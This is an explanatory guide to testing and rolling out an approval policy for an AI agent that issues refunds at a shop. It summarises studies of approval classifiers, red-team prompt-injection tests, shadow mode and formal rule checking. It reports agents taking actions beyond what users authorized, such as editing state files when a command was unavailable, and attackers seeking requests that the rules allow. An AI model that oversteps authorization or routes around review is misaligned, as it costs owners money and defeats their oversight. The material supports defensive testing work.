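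The shop can test the simulator on real refusals before relying on it. The older log records what the agent did after each of the 26 rejected refunds. The tester can start the simulator right after each rejection and compare what the simulated agent does with what the real one did. If the real agent proposed a smaller refund in 13 of the 26 cases and the simulated agent does so in only two, the simulator needs more work. If the two behave similarly, the tester can go on to the 180 held edits and run each one ten times with an approval and ten times with a rejection, for 3,600 runs in all.

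## Requests unlike those in the log

A replay estimates how the draft policy will treat requests like those in the log. Later requests can differ from the logged ones in four ways, and each difference needs its own kind of test.

| Kind of request | Example at the shop | Why the replay score doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Rare request of a known kind | a £900 refund, when nearly all sales are in dollars | the log has few examples or none |
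| New tool or task | a gift card, after the shop gives the agent a tool for issuing them | no rule mentions the tool |
| Request shaped by an attacker | a refund that the agent proposes after reading planted text | the attacker looks for requests that the policy allows |
| Harmful sequence of routine steps | $900 refunds on five of one customer's orders in a week | the panel saw earlier refunds on the same order only |

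### Rare versions of familiar requests

The draft compares the refund amount with 1,000. If the software passes on the number without the currency, a £900 refund runs without review, although it is worth more than $1,000. Replaying a log of dollar refunds can't reveal this mistake, and three or four foreign refunds would be too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

A model that gives the verdicts can do well on ordinary requests and badly on harder versions of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel stale computing jobs, restart unhealthy services or remove stored files. The prompts varied in how specific the instruction was, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerned a low-impact or high-impact system. A fixed rule determined which items the user had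 authorized. Other items had similar names but belonged to someone else or to another system, so the agent could easily act on items the user had not authorized.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
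| Classifier examined the action | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Classifier never examined it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The classifier never examined 93 of the actions because they were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode lets such edits run on the grounds that people can review them later in the project's version history. In this test, however, some of the files recorded the state of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file instead. A replay of only the requests the classifier reviewed would have left out all 93.

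Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode. The rate Ji and colleagues found is still 70.3% without the unexamined edits, so those edits explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the choice of requests. Anthropic used cases that had come up in its employees' work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable and don't contradict each other.

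Their 81% miss rate is also a poor forecast for ordinary use. They ran each prompt once, with one agent model, on invented systems, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since April 2026. A language model labeled the actions, but a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

Error rates also varied with the system's impact, which an average hides. Auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorized actions when the prompt concerned a high-impact system, compared with 9.2% for low-impact systems. The miss rate changed much less, from 88.1% on low-impact systems to 74.7% on high-impact ones. The classifier was more cautious on high-impact systems but not much better at identifying which items the user had meant.

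The shop could face the same problem with a customer who has bought two coffee machines and wants a refund for one. The draft would allow a $640 refund on either order.

### Tools that no rule mentions

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing gift cards. Neither the old policy nor the draft mentions gift cards, and both allow anything they don't mention, so the agent could issue a $5,000 card without review. The draft's replay score wouldn't change, because no request in the log uses the tool.

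The name of a new tool may not be enough to write a rule for it. Wu and colleagues describe a command for updating a database that also deleted three tables. The user had asked for exactly that command, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The researchers' approver, Caper, blocked it because a trial run shrank the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

Yan measured how well a language model can sort unfamiliar tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. The model read each tool's name, description and input format, and its labels were compared with those of three people. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's full set of action labels matched theirs for 69%, and its main label matched for 90%. Yan had chosen many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the rates for a typical collection might be higher. When the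 model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

### Requests shaped by an attacker

An average miss rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who is looking for the misses. If a policy misses 7% of attacks and an attacker can try ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 52%. Once an attacker finds a request that fixed rules allow, it will work every time until someone changes the rules.

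Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks came from three datasets, which covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

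Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On Apollo's held-out set, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the held-out miss rate also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%.

The held-out result is the better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, but it is limited because the same company wrote both sets, and an attacker with different methods might find other weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, the held-out miss rate, or how many harmless actions the stronger classifier blocks. It warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

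An attack test can also measure the agent instead of the approver. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. In the same tests, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

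The shop can avoid this problem by giving the policy the request that the attacker wants the agent to make. If planted text is meant to make the agent refund another customer's order, the tester can write that refund request and replay it, whether or not the current agent would act on the text.

### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose the agent refunds $900 on each of five orders from the same customer in one week. The draft allows every refund. The revised version does too, because it adds up refunds only within each order. The customer gets $4,500 without anyone reviewing the refunds. If the panel sees only the earlier refunds on the same order, it will mark all five requests as routine, and the replay will count all five verdicts as correct.

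One remedy is to keep a history of requests, as Fernandez's engine did, but the shop also has to know which requests to add together. To test a rule that adds requests together, the panel should label some complete customer histories as well as single requests.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tests language models as auditors that check an agent's actions, using attacks that unfold in stages over a long task. Auditors are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful actions blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed. Guessing gives 0.5. Depending on the scenario, an auditor using Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 0.77 and 0.97, and one using GPT-5.5 between 0.49 and 0.96. In a code-review scenario, the four auditor configurations caught only 33% to 78% of the harmful actions.

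The choice of labels also affected the results. In one scenario, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but its add-on instructions required it to write one. The paper labeled 91 actions with this conflict as acceptable because no attack had caused them. GPT-5.5 blocked 86 of these actions and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 31. Those blocks are errors if the test is only about attacks, but many users would want them.

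### Generating requests the agent never made

A tester can go beyond the log by asking, at each step of a task, what else the agent could have requested. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for AgentDojo, an existing collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work. In one banking task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment.

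Ajar steps through the correct series of calls for each task, without running an agent. At each step, it gives the approver alternative calls and records the verdicts. Some alternatives use a tool the task doesn't need, such as a balance check during the rent update. Others use the right tool but omit a value or give a wrong one, for instance one that changes a different payment. The rest are calls that AgentDojo's planted attacks are designed to trigger. Ajar also includes the calls that the task requires, so an approver can't do well by refusing everything.

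The rule that generates a call usually determines its label too. Each unneeded call gets a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether someone could undo it and whether it affects other people or money. Leakage is then

total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered.

Ajar used 97 tasks to produce 10,471 tests of 3,551 different calls. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the rules.

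| Approver | How it decides | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | a model judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | checks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | a model writes rules and updates them during the task | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | a model writes rules once per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
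| Claude Code's auto mode | a model judges each call | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A have nearly the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. The first four approvers' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. Auto mode's leakage is clearly higher, though still below the 35.5% of a rule that allows any call to a tool the task needs. If every unneeded call counts equally, auto mode's leakage rises to 53.7%, which suggests that it blocks the more harmful calls more often.

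Leakage includes calls that may do no harm, such as an unneeded balance check, so it isn't a rate of missed attacks. Sharma and colleagues could test auto mode only on calls that its agent agreed to propose, and they presented those calls without the earlier steps of the task. AgentDojo's own checks confirm 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. Ajar draws values from the simulated accounts, the correct solution and the planted attacks, so it can't cover any others. It also changes only one value at a time, so it can miss failures that need several changes at once.

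The shop could do the same with the conversation about the broken coffee machine. The tester stops the replay just before the $640 refund and replaces that request with, in turn, a $6,400 refund, a new bank account number, and a $640 refund on another customer's order. The draft policy escalates the first two but allows the third because it doesn't check whose order is being refunded. An ordinary replay could not have revealed this gap if every refund in the log was for the right customer.

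Ajar's result for auto mode can be set beside those from other tests:

| What the test set contained | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Calls that a task didn't need, weighted by possible harm | 30% |
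| Unauthorized actions after ambiguous prompts | 81% |

The tests ran over several months and used more than one version of auto mode, so the differences in miss rate don't all come from the test sets. But the range is so wide that a miss rate is of little use without a description of the requests it was measured on.

### Proving a property of the refund rules

If a policy consists of fixed rules, software can check it against all possible requests. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Margrave, a tool that does this for access policies. Margrave turns the rules into a diagram that gives a decision for every combination of yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone is a student and whether they want to assign a grade. It then looks for a combination that violates a stated property.

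Margrave can also list every combination on which two versions of a policy differ. In an example based on a university's grading rules, a careless change gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight new permissions, four of which concerned official grades that assistants shouldn't have been able to access. An administrator could notice the mistake in that list without first specifying a property to check. Fisler and colleagues consider this important because organizations rarely write down everything they require.

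Margrave didn't support complex conditions. Cedar, a policy language developed at AWS, has a newer analysis. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a program that translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them. To compare two policies, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other doesn't. If no such request exists, the policies are equivalent. *AutoCedar* (2026) contrasts this with testing, which compares policies only on a finite list of requests. The solver's answer covers every request that fits the schema, which declares the actions and the information each one carries.

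Cedar's only verdicts are allow and deny, but the shop could treat "deny" as "hold for a person." Let *a* be the amount of a refund and *t* the total already refunded on the same order, with *a* above zero and *t* at least zero. The two versions of the shop's rules are:

- The draft allows the refund if *a* ≤ 1,000.
- The revised draft allows it if *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000 or the shop hasn't dispatched the order.

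The owners want to prove that no refund runs without review if it brings the total on a dispatched order above $1,000. A counterexample would be an allowed refund on a dispatched order with *t* + *a* > 1,000.

For the draft, the solver must find values where *a* ≤ 1,000 and *t* + *a* > 1,000. One solution is *t* = 900 and *a* = 900, which is a split refund. The shop could have found this problem before any customer received a split refund.

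The revised draft allows a refund on a dispatched order only if *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000. A counterexample would be an allowed refund on a dispatched order with *t* + *a* > 1,000, which is impossible, so the property holds for every amount.

The owners can also check whether the revision loosened anything for dispatched orders. A refund that the revision allows but the original draft escalates would need *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000 and *a* > 1,000. Then *t* would be negative, which the assumptions rule out. For orders the shop hasn't dispatched, the solver would return an example such as a $5,000 refund, but the owners intended that change.

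The proof assumes that the facts the policy receives are correct. If two requests for $900 refunds on one order arrive together and the policy judges both before the software records either refund, *t* is zero each time and both refunds run.

The proof also shows only that the rules meet the property the owners stated, not that the owners chose the right property. A $900 refund for a camera that was never returned satisfies that property, and so does a refund to the wrong customer.

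This method doesn't work for a language model's verdicts, because the shop can't write them as a short set of conditions. The shop can still use it to check the fixed rules around the model, for example that they send every change of account number to the model.

### Defaults for unrecognized requests

A policy needs a default verdict for requests that match no rule. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language that denies by default, a property its developers proved with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The default applies only when no rule allows the request. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the engine ignores a rule that causes an error. If the shop wrote a broad rule allowing refunds and a second rule forbidding some of them, an error in the second would let the forbidden refunds run. Checking the rules and requests against the schema beforehand prevents type errors that would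 cause this.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations with agents. By default, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because a file there might control the agent's own permissions. Reading needs no approval, and submitting a computation always does.

The shop could make "escalate" its default and add a rule that allows dollar refunds of up to $1,000. On the older log, this version would give the same 20,000 verdicts as the draft, because every request in it is a dollar refund or an edit to a payout record. The replay therefore can't help the shop choose between the two versions. They differ on gift cards and the £900 refund, both of which the new default would send to a person.

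The cost depends on how often unfamiliar requests arrive. If the agent issues 25 gift cards a day, the new default adds 25 reviews to the draft's average of 6.4. The total stays under the limit of 40 on most days but reaches about 43 on the busiest ones. At $4 a review, the extra reviews cost $100 a day until the owners write a rule for gift cards, so they should write one before they turn the tool on. A default of "deny" would avoid the reviews, but customers would not get their gift cards, and the agent might look for another way to pay them.

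A default also helps only to the extent that the policy can recognize unfamiliar requests. Yan simulated rules that block a whole category of tools, such as those that delete things. The model that sorted the tools let through 14% of those in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent low-confidence cases to a person, the share of tools in the blocked category that could run without review fell to 11%, but needless prompts rose to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools had a confidence score low enough to trigger this default, so the model made most of its mistakes with confidence.

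## From replay to live use

The first draft failed on split refunds and missing returns. Suppose the owners have now written a third draft, and it has met all three pass marks in the final test. It escalates four kinds of request and allows everything else:

- a refund that brings the total refunded on a dispatched order above $1,000
- a refund above $200 when a required return hasn't arrived
- a change of bank account number
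- any request that its rules don't recognize

If the shop turned this draft on for every customer the same day, it would lose money before finding any fault that the stored requests didn't reveal.

### Releasing the draft in steps

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend, but did not test, four phases for introducing a policy engine. First, the engine only logs actions. Next, it runs in shadow mode while reviewers investigate mismatches with current practice. It then enforces rules for a few well-understood kinds of action. Finally, it enforces rules for more kinds of action once the team understands the changed decisions, the review load and how to handle incidents.

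The shop already has a log, so it can begin with shadow mode.

| Step | What the draft controls | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | nothing | it has covered two month-ends, and the shop can explain every verdict that a replay doesn't reproduce | the owners change a rule, which restarts the step |
| 2. Account changes | changes of bank account number | reviewers have decided at least 40 changes, each within two hours | customers miss a payout because a change is still waiting |
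| 3. A tenth of customers | all requests from those customers | two months have passed without a loss above $1,000 that the old policy would have held for review | one such loss occurs |
| 4. All customers | all requests | | one such loss occurs, or reviewers get more than 40 requests in a day |

Account changes come first because a wrong escalation only causes a delay, whereas a refund that wrongly runs costs money. However, reviewers still see every refund above $200 in step 2, and at September's volume they would get about 42 requests a day. They will need help until step 3 brings the average down to 38.

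Step 2 requires 40 decisions because a quiet month might contain only a few account changes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording shared work between people and agents, also lists a minimum number of tasks among its example conditions for giving an agent more freedom. Other conditions include no critical incidents and a person's sign-off. Each organization sets the actual limits.

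### What shadow mode adds

PayPal uses shadow mode to try out new rules for its AI gateway, which carries requests from employees and applications to language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway always measures usage, while a separate switch determines whether a rule blocks anyone. One reason is that a new budget counts money people spent before the rule existed. If an administrator adds a monthly limit on the 20th and enforces it immediately, anyone already over the limit loses access. The shop would have the same problem with a rule that adds up a customer's refunds over 30 days. PayPal's rules cover model access and spending, not agents' actions, and the paper doesn't report how many faulty rules shadow mode has caught.

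AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a form of shadow mode for agents' tool calls that counts the requests whose outcome a new policy would have changed. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the policy won't block current traffic. For the shop, a count of zero would mean something was broken, because the draft should change about 36 verdicts a day. The mode also tests each new policy separately, so if the shop added a broad rule that allows refunds and a narrow one that forbids some of them, the broad rule would appear to let through refunds that the narrow one would stop.

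Shadow mode uses current requests, which may reflect a new product or a Christmas rush that the stored log doesn't cover. It also tests whether the draft policy can get the facts it needs, because the policy has to look them up instead of receiving them from the tester. If one in ten warehouse lookups failed and the policy escalated those refunds, reviewers would get about four extra requests a day.

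Facts can also arrive late, so two $900 refunds a minute apart can each look like the first. The shop can check for such errors overnight by rebuilding the totals from payment records and rerunning the draft policy. A changed verdict suggests that a fact was missing or late.

Shadow mode finds more problems in some systems than in others. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated upgrades to a robot arm's skills, and shadow mode revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that sandbox tests alone didn't show.

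But in shadow mode nobody waits because of the draft policy, and nobody reviews what it would have escalated. A new bank account number still goes straight into the payout record. The shop therefore can't find out how long customers would wait, what the agent would do in the meantime, or whether a reviewer would recognize a thief. It can learn something about refunds between $200 and $1,000, because reviewers still decide on these under the old policy. The shop can read each refund they reject that the draft would have allowed.

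### A check that misfired on its first day

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports a case in which shadow mode caught a fault that offline tests had missed. Wu runs an agent system that writes regular digests and analyses. Wu built a check to detect when the system turns an internal error into fluent but false text, as when it wrote about a "platform crisis" based on a captured error page. The check isn't an approval policy, but Wu also had to decide when it was ready to act.

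In offline tests, the check flagged all six known failures and none of the four sound outputs. On its first production run, in shadow mode, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text misfired because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field. If the check had been in force, the false alarm would have recurred daily and lowered the system's quality scores. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the check then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without firing.

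The offline score was the same before and after the fix, so it couldn't distinguish the faulty rule from the repaired one. There were no false alarms on the four sound outputs, but with so few cases, the long-run false alarm rate could still be as high as 53%.

The 26 days without an alarm are better evidence that the repaired check seldom raises false alarms. They don't show that it can catch a failure, because a check that never worked would also have raised no alarms. The check raised none in the next 12 recorded days either, when it was in force, so Wu reports its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined instead of 100%. This caution was reasonable because the check had missed all four offline examples of failures that it had no rule for.

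Before reading the shadow results, Wu had decided that a clean period would be enough to turn the check on. This is reasonable for a check that only raises alarms, because if it raises none, the system runs much as it did before. The shop's draft removes reviews, so failing to escalate a bad request could cost the shop money. During shadow mode, the shop should send the draft one fake account change a day and confirm that it logs "escalate".

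### Going back

If step 3 or 4 goes wrong, the shop should return to step 2, which holds every change of account number and keeps the $200 limit for refunds. It shouldn't go back to the old policy, which allows all of those changes.

Somebody must also have the authority to order a return to the old policy. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. It also notes that restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done. After a month of step 3, the agent would have made about 104 refunds that the old policy would have held. The shop should keep a list of these refunds, which one person could check in about ten hours.

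The switch from shadow mode to enforcement may not work. Before enforcing the check, Wu found that the setting for doing so never reached the program, which would have stayed in shadow mode. An audit on the first day of enforcement found that the alarms arrived too late to affect the quality scores, although they were reported as doing so. At PayPal, a failed policy update leaves the last good version running, so the gateway shows administrators which version they saved and which one it enforces. The shop can test its switch by sending a fake account change and checking that the change waits for a reviewer.

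The shop should also test going back to the earlier version. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, this worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a skill drifted after activation. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends testing the procedure every quarter and triggering it automatically when quality falls below a set threshold. An automatic trigger suits a growing queue or missing data, but the shop needs a person to decide on suspected fraud, because the evidence is rarely a single number.

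### What to watch after release

The shop should count escalations by type, since the total can stay level while its parts change. In September there were 135 refunds above $1,000, or about 31 a week, and with random variation most weeks would have between 21 and 42. The shop should investigate a week with only 12, because sales may have fallen or customers may have learned to ask for less than $1,000.

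In an override, a person replaces the agent's proposed decision, for example by cutting a $1,200 refund to $1,050. Shahid and colleagues would record the change, the reason, and whether the reviewer kept the agent's intent. If reviewers mostly adjust amounts, the agent is right to propose refunds but gets the amounts wrong, whereas if they mostly refuse refunds, it is proposing refunds it shouldn't. Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming that overrides are correct, since reviewers can be rushed or biased.

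Measures of queue time should include the longest wait as well as the average, because a customer who changes banks the day before a payout can't wait until Monday. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that teams may also start to bypass the policy if there are too many reviews. Planted requests show whether reviewers have begun approving by habit.

Harm is often discovered late. A customer may notice a changed account number only when the month-end payout fails to arrive. The shop should therefore record each loss under the date of the request and treat the newest month's figure as incomplete. A month without losses in step 3 is also weak evidence that the draft is safe. If each of the 104 unreviewed refunds had a 1% chance of being wrong, there would still be a 35% chance that none was. Once the draft controls all refunds, reviewers no longer see most of the mid-sized ones, so random reviews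 become the main way to find misses that nobody complains about.

### Changes that require a new test

AWS describes three risk tiers for changes to an agent. Minor edits to its instructions need only automated checks, new tools also need a colleague's review, and a new model needs approval from technical and business leads. The tiers determine who approves a change, but the shop must choose its tests according to the kind of change.

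| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| A rule or limit | replay the log, then test on requests that nobody used to write the rule |
| A new tool | write requests for it, then run the policy in shadow mode |
| The agent's model or instructions | collect requests from the new agent and replay those |
| The automatic reviewer's model or instructions | replay requests with known answers several times |
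| The source of a fact, such as a new warehouse system | compare old and new values, then return to shadow mode |

A new agent model may propose different refunds from the old one, so the shop has to collect those proposals before it can test the policy on them in a replay. The shop's rules are fixed, so replaying the old log would give exactly the same verdicts and could falsely reassure the shop. If the shop used an automatic reviewer, it would also need to run a replay after even a small edit to the reviewer's instructions, because they are part of the policy.

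A new test may be necessary even when the shop has changed nothing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring which tools an agent calls and testing again when the pattern shifts. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that handle faults in computer services, proposes returning a system to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the coverage of its monitoring data changes. The system would stay in shadow mode until new replays and a new limited release had gone well.

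The log already stores the policy version for replays. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this also lets an auditor reproduce a decision under the rules in force at the time. The shop should also log the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools so that it can trace a problem to its cause.

### Turning incidents into test cases

Suppose a customer does get five $900 refunds in a week and never returns the goods. The shop stores the five requests in order, with the facts the policy had at the time. The panel decides that the first should run and the other four should go to a person. The shop also writes a harmless counterpart, such as five $60 refunds to a regular customer. It then confirms that the current draft fails the $900 case and the corrected draft passes it. Every later draft has to pass both cases.

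Wu adds a useful check, which is to turn off the rule meant to catch the incident and see whether the test fails. If the test still passes, it isn't testing that rule. Wu's system once had 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months.

A test can also check the wrong thing. One of Wu's nightly summaries took nearly all its citations from a single month. The first repair passed 22 new tests but only moved the bias to the other end of the archive, because the tests checked the mechanism and not which months a reader would see. The shop's test should likewise check whether the customer received the money without a review, since a test that only checks whether the software adds up refunds correctly could pass while unreviewed refunds still go out.

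Some incidents don't belong in the policy's tests. Wu found that 16 of 24 past incidents had left nothing in the output for the check to read. If the shop's policy escalated a bad refund and a reviewer then approved the refund, the policy worked, and the case is more useful as a planted request. The shop should also exclude the incident cases from its estimate of recall, as it does with the boundary cases.

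### The test record

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would preserve the software versions, a hash of the policy, the raw verdicts, and hashes of the labelers' files so that others can repeat a test. The shop stores these with a one-page record of the final test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Draft 3, with the four rules above; replaces a $200 refund limit |
| Pass marks | at least 95% of high-value actions escalated; no account change missed; at most 40 reviews a day; signed August 28, 2026 |
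| Requests | 6,725 from September 1–30, 2026, with one month-end; excludes 25 small refunds with missing facts |
| Earlier use of these requests | none |
| Replay check | the old policy reproduced every logged verdict |
| Labels | two panelists, who didn't see the verdicts, agreed on 99.1% (kappa 0.85); a third settled 60 disagreements |
| High-value actions escalated | 196 of 200 (98%); at least 95% in the long run, with 95% confidence, if misses are independent |
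| Misses | four refunds of $700 to $940, split across orders by two customers |
| Account changes missed | 0 of 48; the long-run rate could be up to 6% |
| Routine actions escalated | 14 of 6,500 (0.2%) |
| Reviews | 7 a day on average, 19 on the busiest day |
| Written cases | 46 of 48 correct; allows a refund on another customer's order, and $900 refunds on two orders from one customer |
| Reviewers | refused 20 of 25 planted requests; the true rate could be 61% to 91% |
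| Not tested | how the agent and customers respond to the new verdicts; Christmas traffic; attackers who know the limit |
| Decision | start shadow mode October 12; correct both failed cases and test again on October's requests before step 2 |
| Authority to stop | head of fraud prevention, alone |

An outsider could check the decision against this record. The draft meets all three marks, but the first only narrowly. The four misses came from only two customers, so they aren't independent, and the long-run recall could be below 95%. The refund on another customer's order is a more serious problem, because the shop knows the draft would allow it. Shadow mode can go ahead despite these problems because the draft can't release any money in it, but they are good reasons not to let the draft approve refunds yet.
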